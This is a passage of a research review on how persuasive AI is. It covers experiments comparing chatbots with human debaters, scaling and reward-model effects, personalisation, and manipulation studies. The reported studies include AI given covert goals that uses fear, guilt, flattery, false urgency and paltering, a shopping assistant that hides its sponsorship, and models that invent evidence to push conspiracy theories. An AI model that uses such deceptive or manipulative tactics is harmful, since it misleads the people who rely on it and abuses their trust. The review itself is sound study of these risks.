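Most of these people had probably not changed their minds. The AI increased signing mainly among those who already supported the petition, and it shifted opinions mainly among those who did not. In the 2026 experiment, support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations. The AI mainly got people to act on a view they already held, which is useful to a campaign but easier than converting an opponent.

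The study also complicates the explanation based on facts. Instructing the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, which let the AI combine all the others. Other strategies included asking people to plan exactly when they would act or to imagine regretting that they hadn't. These different approaches worked about equally well, which suggests that spending several minutes on the cause mattered more than the technique.

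Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the 2025 experiment, the effect on opinions had almost no correlation with the effect on signing (0.05). Across the eight strategies in 2026, the correlation was 0.18. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that studies of opinion may be a poor guide to behaviour. They may be right, but with so few combinations, the analysis could easily have missed a true correlation of about 0.5.

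The petition experiments had no human persuaders. The researchers compared their results with published trials and found effects similar to, and often larger than, those of face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, but the trials differed from the experiments in too many ways to show whether AI or people persuade better. The donation experiment is therefore better evidence that AI can beat professionals at getting people to act. The reason for the AI's lead is much less clear. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, and participants also rated it above the canvassers on everything from emotional appeal to getting them to plan their donation. The experiment didn't include an AI limited to human speed, so it doesn't show whether the lead depended on writing more.

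### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the contest about the same issues again, typically after ten months, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on opinions replied.

| Persuader | Effect straight after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

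Only 14% of the AI's effect and 5% of the humans' effect remained, but the human figure is so uncertain that the two effects could have faded at the same rate. The AI was still 1.5 points more persuasive (0.5 to 2.4), down from 5.6 points among the same people at the start.

Some effect remained after ten months, which is a good reason to think that some people really changed their minds. Someone who moved a slider to please the researchers would have little reason to give the same answer that much later. The result is also evidence against the idea that a rapid flood of claims produces only a shallow change that wears off unusually fast. But a lead of 1.5 points is small, and an AI would probably need to speak to people repeatedly to maintain a larger one.

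About four and a half months after their conversation, people received another £1 and could again give some of it away. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave.

### What the lead implies about headroom

The AI outperformed the coached debaters by roughly 4 points using ordinary models and a simple instruction, without any training specifically for the experiment. A better persuader might increase that lead.

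AI probably can't persuade people much more simply by writing faster. An increase from about 12 claims to 37 went with a gain of 4.2 points. If every doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, as the researchers' fitted line implies, each one adds about 2.6 points. To reach 20 points, the AI would have to make roughly 190 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or one every four or five seconds. Even at only 25 words each, those claims would take about 20 minutes to read. These figures are rough, but a large further gain would have to come from better claims or a different approach.

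The study's rules may also explain some of the AI's lead. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep humans from using AI-written text, and they didn't let humans type while waiting for a reply. In a real campaign, a canvasser could keep a file of prepared answers and send 300 words in a few seconds. A human with such a file, or a team sharing one conversation, might win back much of the 4 points, though either would cost far more than an AI.

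Tadepalli describes AI as superhuman at persuasion "on paper", which is right in the sense that no person can compose 294 words in a second. But the AI used its speed to move opinions by about 14 points, while coached debaters moved them by 10, so people can achieve the same kind of result. Linch places AI somewhere between the average person and the average professional at persuasion in general, giving more weight to its apparently limited influence outside experiments. That seems too low for typed policy arguments, but it may be right for the much wider range of skills Linch has in mind, such as building relationships and founding ideologies.

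This contest also didn't test manipulation. The AI had instructions to inform people, though some of its claims were false, and its human opponents were debaters and fundraisers, not swindlers. The quiz experiment comes closer to testing manipulation because it rewarded people for misleading others, but those persuaders were amateurs.

The setting favoured the AI in one respect. Participants had agreed to take part and earned about £12 an hour, so they had a reason to read long messages that they might have skimmed or closed at home. Impatient readers would hurt a persuader who relies on writing a lot more than one who sends two sentences at a time.

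Text may also have put the humans at a disadvantage, since they couldn't use their voice, face or presence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in writing, so the disadvantage may be small for a prepared message. It could be larger in a negotiation or a courtroom, where people respond to each other's standing and manner.

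The human persuaders, like the AI, were strangers to the people they talked to. Friends can be unusually persuasive by text, and a doctor can rely on a patient's existing trust instead of having to earn it in 14 minutes. An AI being more persuasive than a stranger, even a champion debater, is no evidence that it could persuade someone to ignore their doctor's advice or to hand over their savings despite a daughter's warnings.

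## What makes AI more persuasive and where the gains shrink

The AI systems that beat champion debaters were ordinary commercial models following a simple instruction. Developers could try to improve on them by making the models larger, training them to persuade, or giving them better instructions or more information about each person. How much more persuasive AI could become depends on how much each of these methods adds, and on whether the gains shrink as developers push it further.

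The most detailed evidence comes from the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, published in *Science*, which covered 19 models and 707 political issues. Most of the 76,977 participants, all British adults, chatted with an AI that tried to persuade them on one of these issues. An AI with web access checked the 466,769 factual claims the models made. On a sample of messages, its accuracy ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

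The average conversation moved opinions by about 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added.

| Change | Added effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.6 points |
| Picking the best of several replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of several replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | 0.3 (not distinguishable from zero) |
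| Telling the AI to give information | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

### Larger models

Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the computing power that went into training a model. In a logarithmic relation, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the other. Here, every tenfold increase in computing power went with another 1.59 points of persuasion:

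gain in points = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computing power ÷ old computing power)

Ten times as much computing power should add about 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much should add about 3.2. Doubling it should add only about half a point. The gains never stop altogether, but each further 1.6 points takes another tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, gaining 10 points would take nearly two million times as much.

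The slope of 1.59 comes from pooling models with different chat training. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some open models identical chat training, so these differed in little but size. Other models kept the training their developers had given them.

| Models | Gain from 10 times more computing power (95% interval) | Gain from 100 times more |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6 points (1.1 to 2.1) | 3.2 points |
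| Identical chat training | 1.8 (1.4 to 2.3) | 3.7 |
| Developers' own training | 0.3 (−1.2 to 1.9) | 0.6 |

The bottom row includes the most capable models, and among them larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 probably took about 5 and 12 times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o, but the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive, at 11.8 points compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. The interval is so wide that size could have no effect on how persuasive these models are, or as much effect as it has for the rest.

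An earlier experiment, reported in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), found similar returns for written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 24 models write 720 messages on ten American political issues and tested the messages on 25,982 people. A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. The largest models, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than one with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which was probably at least 40 times smaller.

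Larger models may have done better in that experiment mainly because they made fewer basic mistakes. Some small models wrote incoherently, wandered off the topic or failed to argue for the side they had been given. Once the researchers adjusted for this, size no longer had a detectable effect. The largest models already had perfect scores for coherence and relevance, so they could gain nothing more that way. That would explain why the gains shrank, although the analysis was exploratory and can't establish the cause.

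Extending either line to models larger than those tested is risky, because different curves can fit the same data and then diverge. A logarithmic line through the results for single messages implies that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be 2.9 points more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be 5.8 points more persuasive. An S-shaped curve fitted slightly better, and it predicts a gain of less than 1 point for the 3-trillion model and 1.25 points for the 30-trillion model. The researchers also had to guess the size of the commercial models. If GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus were larger than they assumed, the evidence for the S-shaped curve is stronger.

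The true effect could also be higher than either curve. A more capable model might discover a way of persuading people that no smaller model could use, and that couldn't be predicted from smaller models' results. The newer models in the 2026 contest with debaters moved opinions by about 13 points, but the contest had different issues, longer conversations and a different comparison group, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

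### Training for persuasion

Developers first train language models to predict text, then train them further to be useful assistants. This second stage, called post-training, can affect persuasiveness more than a model's size does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o, which they believed to be the same size. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, a larger gain than the trend predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI had not published what it changed, so nobody outside the company knows which part of the training was responsible.

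The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. The simpler method was to train a model to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This had no detectable effect on persuasion.

The more successful method used a reward model, which scores another model's output. This one was a copy of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how much the person would be persuaded. At each turn of a new conversation, the AI wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest.

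Using a reward model to choose among possible replies made open models 2.3 points more persuasive. The effect of a small open model with 8 billion parameters rose from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. A group without much money could therefore build a model about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024. But the method added only about 0.6 points to the commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between.

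Simple statistics show why choosing between replies has diminishing returns. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's possible replies follows a bell curve. The expected gain from picking the reply with the highest score is then

gain = *r* × *s* × *m*

where *r* is the correlation between the scores and the replies' true persuasiveness, *s* is the standard deviation of that persuasiveness, and *m* is how many standard deviations the best of a batch is above average. For 12 replies *m* is about 1.6, for 20 it is 1.9, and for 1,000 it is 3.2. Writing 50 times as many replies would therefore increase the gain by only about 70%. A more accurate reward model or a more varied set of replies would probably help more.

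The experiments didn't fully test either possibility. All the replies in a batch followed the same instruction, such as to tell stories or to give facts, so the reward model could never switch strategy. It also only filtered the AI's replies and didn't teach it to write better ones. The researchers did not try reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and adjusts based on the results, as AlphaGo did.

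Collecting feedback takes a lot of people's time, though. At the usual nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations take about 8,400 hours. A company with a popular chatbot has far more conversations than that, but it seldom knows what its users believed before and after each one. It knows much more about whether they came back the next day, so it could more easily train a model to hold people's attention than to change their minds.

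### Information and accuracy

The researchers randomly gave each AI one of eight instructions. Telling the AI to use facts and evidence worked best. The effect of the next best instruction was 1.4 points larger than that of a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the AI to listen first, as in deep canvassing, or to appeal to the person's moral values made it less persuasive than the basic instruction did.

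The strategies that produced more factual claims were generally more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim. The gain per claim may shrink as claims accumulate. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 contest, removing the limits on the AI's speed and message length added 25 claims and 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim. The two studies differed in too many ways for this comparison to be firm evidence, but we would expect the gain to shrink if people hear the best arguments first or stop paying attention.

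The reward model seems to have worked mostly by picking replies that were better in some way other than making more claims. It added only about one claim per conversation to the open models, which at 0.3 points each would explain less than a sixth of its 2.3-point gain. So there is room to improve the quality of an AI's arguments as well as their number, at least for weaker models.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Overall, the checking system rated 81% of claims as more accurate than not. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims passed, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its accuracy was also about 12.5 points lower than the older, less persuasive version's. The reward model reduced the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. Training on persuasive conversations, which had not made them more persuasive, raised their accuracy by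 about 5 points.

The false claims were probably a side effect rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more false claims were no more persuasive after accounting for the total number of claims. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that a model asked for many facts may run out of reliable ones and resort to weaker material. If so, a model that knew more, or could look things up, might be able to give just as many facts without losing accuracy.

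### Conversation

Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A conversation lets the AI answer objections, but it also takes longer and contains more text, so this comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from the exchange itself. Participants chose how long to talk, from two to ten turns, so the researchers couldn't measure whether each further turn added less persuasion.

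By contrast, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message in two studies on controversial American issues. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier studies of this kind were smaller than theirs, and a small study can easily miss a 3-point advantage. People may also have firmer opinions on the issues Argyle and colleagues chose than on many of the 707 in the British experiments.

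### Personalisation

Before language models, advertisers had little success in showing that they could persuade people by targeting their personalities. AI can write a new message for each person, but personalisation made it only slightly more persuasive in the *Science* experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues told some models participants' initial opinions and their reasons, trained others on conversations that included such details along with facts like age and party, and gave the same information to some of the reward models. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point.

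In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 up to nine facts about each reader, such as their age and political affiliation. They found no persuasive benefit from tailoring single messages to these facts.

| Message from GPT-4 | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Not tailored | 6.2 points |
| Tailored to the reader | 4.8 |
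| Tailored to somebody unlike the reader | 3.1 |

The difference between the top two rows could be chance. Giving GPT-4 more facts didn't help significantly either.

Matz and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion in 2024. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that they had ChatGPT write marketing, political and health messages to match people's personality or political outlook. People found the matched messages more persuasive than generic ones, and were also more influenced by them on outcomes such as how much they were willing to pay or donate.

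Part of the conflict may come from what the studies measured. A message that suits someone's personality can seem persuasive without changing their opinion of a policy. An effect on willingness to pay is harder to dismiss, but personality may matter more to shopping than to politics. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, also suggests that the topic and the contents of the user's profile explain some of the disagreement. It cites the debates in which GPT-4, given a few facts about its opponents, changed more minds than human debaters did, but that comparison doesn't show how much those facts contributed.

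Another reason could be thin data, since knowing that someone is 52 and votes Conservative doesn't help much in predicting what would change her mind about sanctions on China. AI can increasingly find out more. For *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* (2026), Paleka, Lermen and colleagues built an AI agent that investigated consenting volunteers using sources anyone can search online. It answered intrusive questions about their families, relationships and location as well as professional investigators did, at an eighteenth of the cost. In one dossier, it worked out a home address from the family's email domain. Chatbots can also get people to volunteer such facts. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* reports that chatbots built for the purpose got users to reveal up to 12.5 times more.

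AISI used a guessing game to test how well people and AI can infer hidden personal facts from conversation. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) lists this kind of inference among the abilities AISI's research has demonstrated in AI. The game measures only the first step in personalised persuasion, which is learning about someone. A persuader would still have to know which argument works on a person like that.

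Current systems may fail at this second step. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may lack information about what particular groups believe, or may treat everyone in a group as holding its most common view. A message aimed at a stereotypical Democrat could easily put off a Democrat who doesn't fit the stereotype. Their results suggest that such errors make messages less persuasive, since messages tailored to the wrong sort of person were only half as persuasive as untailored ones.

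It is also unclear how much an AI could gain by personalising its arguments. If everyone responds to the same information in much the same way, as Coppock argues, then perfect knowledge of a person would add little. The formula for choosing between replies applies here too, with *s* now measuring how much better or worse an argument works on one person than on people in general. Suppose *s* is 1 point and an AI picks the best of 20 arguments for each person. If its predictions have a correlation of 0.23 with the truth, it gains about 0.43 points, the same as in the experiments, and perfect predictions would raise that to only 1.9 points. If *s* were 5 and the correlation 0.046, the gain would still be 0.43 points, but perfect predictions would raise it to more than 9. The small effect of personalisation so far is consistent with both cases, so we can't tell from it how much a better judge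 of people could achieve.

Personalisation might also look weak because the AI already tailors any conversation to what the person says. If someone tells it that sanctions would raise prices, that is more useful than knowing their age. This can't explain the results for single messages, where the reader never replies.

The remaining explanation is that contact was too short. An AI might need weeks to learn what moves a person, and hardly any experiments have lasted that long. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people ask an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third knew nothing about the user. Whichever version people used, their sense of closeness to the AI and their view of its competence changed mainly through repeated use. Personalisation did affect how much they disclosed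 and how they responded to advice. In the month-long trial of relationship-seeking models, remembering past chats made people see the AI more as a friend but didn't make it more enjoyable to use. None of these models was meant to change anyone's mind, so the value of personalisation for long-term persuasion remains untested.

### All the methods together

The gains can't just be added together, because several of the methods work partly by producing more claims. To estimate what the methods could achieve together, Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to predict which combinations of AI model, training, instruction and personalisation would work best, then examined the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive.

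| | Average conversation | Predicted best 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on everyone | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who began opposed | 15.2 | 26.5 |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points gained, so the best combination mostly used one method more intensively. The 15.9 figure also covers only combinations the researchers had already tried. None included a model that had practised persuasion through reinforcement learning or had got to know the person over months.

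## Whether manipulative tactics work better than honest argument

The most persuasive combinations in the British experiments mostly gave people more facts, which an honest persuader could also do. How much more persuasive AI could become is therefore a separate question from how much more manipulative it could become. The második depends on how much deceit, pressure and emotional tactics add to the effect of honest argument. The best way to find out is to give an AI the same goal with and without those tactics, but few researchers have done so.

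### Google DeepMind's comparison

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such test, a set of nine experiments run for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The experiments covered three kinds of decision. In public policy, people gave their opinion of a proposal, such as reforming India's farm subsidies. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less risky.

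The researchers randomly assigned people to chat with one of two versions of the AI model Gemini 3 Pro or to read a set of cards that made a one-sided case. Both versions had a covert goal, such as promoting the risky fund. The researchers told one to pursue its goal with manipulative tactics and the other not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Neither was fully honest, since both hid their goals, but comparing them is a fair way to measure what the tactics add.

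Another AI searched the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency

At least one manipulative tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies from the AI instructed to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the AI given only a goal. These counts are rough because the AI that checked the replies was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set made up largely of borderline ones.

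The results are odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't. Among people who initially disagreed on a policy question with the AI that had only a goal, 232 switched sides and 276 did not, so the odds of switching were 0.84. Among those who read cards opposing their view, 174 switched and 379 did not, so the odds were 0.46. Dividing 0.84 by 0.46 gives an odds ratio of about 1.8. A ratio of 1 would mean the AI did no better than the cards.

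| Outcome | AI with manipulative tactics (95% interval) | AI with only a covert goal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: view strengthened | 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) | 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) |
| Policy: switched sides | 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) | 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) |
| Policy: signed a petition | 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) | 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) |
| Policy: donated | 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) | 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) |
| Finance: preference strengthened | 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) | 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) |
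| Finance: switched funds | 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) | 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) |
| Finance: invested a bonus | 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) | 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) |
| Health: preference strengthened | 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) | 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) |
| Health: switched supplements | 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) | 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) | 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) |
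| Health: paid for a trial | 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) | 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) |

On public policy, the two AIs did not differ significantly on any outcome, though the manipulative one used the tactics more than three times as often. About 49% of people switched sides after talking to the manipulative AI, compared with 46% for the other AI and 31% for the cards. The 3-point difference between the AIs is compatible with anything from a small disadvantage for the tactics to a 9-point advantage.

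Three of the other comparisons did favour the tactics. The manipulative version strengthened more people's preferences in finance and health, and got more people to switch supplements. It was never significantly better at getting people to act. Still, its ratio was higher in 11 of the 12 rows and equal in the other, so the tactics may well have helped a little.

In health, oddly, the AI with only a goal did worse than the cards. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the manipulative version in health and more than 4 for both versions in finance. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training on medical subjects may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions, which made the conversation dull. If so, the manipulative version may have done better in health mainly because its conversations were less dull. The researchers didn't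 count tactics in the health conversations, so nobody knows how often the manipulative version used them there.

People in India also responded differently from people in Britain and the United States on nearly every outcome. That comparison combined people who read cards with people who used a chatbot, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country change a rating or give up a bonus, regardless of what persuades them.

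### A hidden goal without special tactics

A smaller experiment also found no gain from tactics. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas about money or emotions. Each had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying something excessive or blaming oneself for a conflict. An AI assistant then discussed the options with them.

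| Assistant | Switched to a harmful option, money | Switched to a harmful option, emotions | Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden goal and psychological tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for money: 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden goal.)

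Adding tactics such as flattering charm, guilt trips and urgency made people more suspicious about money but no more likely to choose badly. The large gap between the neutral assistant and the other two is harder to interpret, because the neutral assistant was trying to help people rather than arguing honestly for the same option. Some of the harmful options were products that didn't exist, so no one could have argued for them honestly. Deceit lets a persuader promote such options, even if it works no better than honest argument elsewhere.

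In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice, and gave some versions of the AI hidden goals and manipulative tactics. They scored the conversations with four existing automated methods for judging manipulation and persuasion. The scores did not correlate with how far people's beliefs moved. The tactics may have had little effect, or the methods may have failed to detect the ones that worked.

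### Selling books

A shopping assistant has a strong commercial reason to manipulate people, and it has more control than a debater because it chooses what to show them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it. Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

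| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| AI, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| AI that tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| AI that tried to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| AI that tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

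The persuasive AI led half of the people who would have chosen an unsponsored book from the search page to choose a sponsored one instead (a persuasion rate of 50%).

That effect is very large, but the choice mattered little to most participants. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, more than 60% of people in every group took the dollar. Steering someone between two novels they would give up for a dollar is much easier than steering them between two mortgages. Salvi and colleagues point out that people kept the books the AI had pushed about as often as people in the other groups kept theirs, so the AI had not left them with books they wanted less. When people learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by only about 5 percentage points.

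Telling the AI to hide its intentions reduced sales of the sponsored books by 20.5 points, while warning people and labelling those books reduced sales by 5.7 points, which could be chance. To stay hidden, the AI had to tone down the methods that worked. A company might still prefer the hidden version if it cares more about its reputation than about each sale.

The AI seldom invented facts about the books. More often it raised doubts about the unsponsored ones or described them in a few flat words. These two tactics were more strongly associated with success than any form of praise for the sponsored books, although nearly every sponsored book got so much praise that the effect of praise was hard to measure. Most of what the AI told people may have been true, but it misled them about which book suited them best. This is called paltering, and it worked because people expected a shopping assistant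 to be even-handed.

### Which tactics go with success

In the DeepMind study, people were also more likely to change their beliefs in the direction the AI wanted in conversations where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the user. In conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, they were less likely to change their beliefs or to act. The researchers did not correct for testing many associations at once, so some of these associations may be due to chance.

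Flattery may work better than guilt. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss some of them with an adviser who argued for an assigned answer. Only flattery and misleading statements, out of 14 features of the conversations, were associated with the adviser's success after the researchers controlled for the other features.

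These findings are all correlations, and the cause could run the other way. An AI may turn to guilt because someone is already resisting, or compliment someone because they have just agreed. Jones and colleagues partly dealt with this by looking only at the AI's first message and adjusting for what the person had written before it. Flattery in that message was still associated with about two and a half times the odds of success, but they did not randomly assign who received it.

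The pattern is plausible because guilt and fear make a conversation unpleasant, and a user can stop listening. Flattery and quiet disparagement give the user less reason to object.

AI may also be bad at emotional pressure. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) found that language models persuade mostly through logic and evidence in everyday conversations, while people rely more on emotion, social norms and what others say. Testing guilt trips with a model trained to be polite may therefore be a poor way to measure how well they work for a controlling spouse.

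### What permission to lie adds

The clearest evidence on deceit comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that talking to an AI durably reduced people's belief in such theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether an AI could also increase it. They recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory of their own choosing, and randomly assigned each to an AI that argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, a fact-checking AI rated 91% of the theories false.

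| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | When it argued against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 points | −12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

The first two versions were allowed to invent evidence, and they were about as good at increasing belief in conspiracies as at reducing it. Telling the AI to use only accurate claims cut the effect of arguing for a conspiracy by almost two-thirds. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the AI did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. In the rest, it was still about a third less persuasive than the standard version. The AI was about as effective at arguing against conspiracies with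 the instruction as without it.

Lying therefore seems to help mainly when the position being argued is false. The estimate of a third is rough, because each version was tested on a separate sample, and the people who talked to the truthful version were about ten years younger on average. Telling more lies doesn't necessarily make an AI more persuasive. In a fourth experiment, 41% of Claude Opus 4.6's claims for a conspiracy were false, compared with 89% of Gemini 3 Pro's, yet Claude raised belief by 23 points and Gemini by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote conspiracies and reduced belief in them even when instructed to increase it.

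The truthful version still made people more inclined to believe things that were mostly false, by picking out suggestive facts and leaving out the context. A filter that checks an AI's claims one at a time would let most of this through.

After the first experiment, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them, and had another AI rebut its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its starting level. These people changed their minds back once they knew what the first AI had done, which is a good sign that it had manipulated them. Most of the book buyers did not change their minds back. But the correction in the first experiment came immediately and from another persuasive AI, and people outside an experiment may never receive one.

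### Whether persuasion by facts is good news

The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive* (2025), considers it good news for human reason that AI persuades largely through facts. It has to cite evidence and make arguments, as people do, whereas people would have little defence against a secret phrase or psychological trick that could control their minds. Stafford compares AI to books, which have been able to spread lies for centuries without giving their authors control over everyone. He expects that people will stop trusting models that lie to them, and that those whose case best fits the truth will have the advantage in the long run.

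Stafford also gives a pessimistic view, in which each side finds, distorts or invents facts to suit itself until facts lose their value. He thinks this already happens to some extent, but that discussion, journalism and fact-checking keep facts from losing all their value.

The main objection is that people respond to claims that look like facts, whether or not they are true. Costello and colleagues describe the process as "truth-blind from the receiver's side", because nobody can check a long list of claims during a conversation. In their first two experiments, people rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them. Accuracy also made no apparent difference in the debaters' contest.

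Jones and colleagues found that people can sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones when an AI argues for them, depending on what they already know. Across four experiments, AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. The gap was only about 1 percentage point for people who had been 50% confident in their own answer, but 17 points for those who had been 90% confident. This fits Mercier's account of how people check claims. It also means people are least protected on unfamiliar subjects, which they are most likely to ask an AI about.

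Stafford's prediction about trust holds only if people find out that the AI was wrong. In one experiment, people discussed four questions with an AI that was either right every time or wrong every time. It then tried to talk them out of a correct answer that they were, on average, 95% sure of.

| | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| People saw the correct answer after each question | 67% persuaded | 21% persuaded |
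| People never saw the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust the bad adviser when they saw the correct answers, but its record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The participants were students who had no money at stake and were told not to look anything up, so people with more at stake might do better. But with many real questions, such as whether a policy will work or whether a pension is a good one, people don't learn the answer in time.

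Some evidence also supports Stafford. In the first conspiracy experiment, the AI moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, but only 7% when it argued for one. In the fourth, people wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a conspiracy theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points, but when it argued for one, that proportion rose by at most 9 points. People seem more careful about what they would say in public than about what they privately suspect.

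Stafford is probably right that AI persuades people by engaging their reasoning rather than bypassing it, but this is only partly reassuring, because false or selected evidence can mislead even a careful reasoner. The protection he relies on comes mostly from hearing the other side or finding out the correct answer, and an AI that becomes someone's main source of information could make both less likely.

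### Tactics that researchers cannot test

These experiments cover only mild tactics. Ethics rules require researchers to obtain consent, limit harm and reveal any deception afterwards, so they can't test some of the methods that real manipulators rely on.

Asking for consent puts people on their guard. Costello and colleagues' consent form warned that some of the information might be inaccurate, which a swindler wouldn't do. Researchers who skip consent risk losing the study, as happened with the covert experiment on Reddit. Screening removes the people most likely to be hurt, who may also be the most susceptible. Sabour and colleagues, for example, excluded anyone whose physical or mental health might make the experiment distressing. Debriefing ends the influence within the hour, so it can't build up over months.

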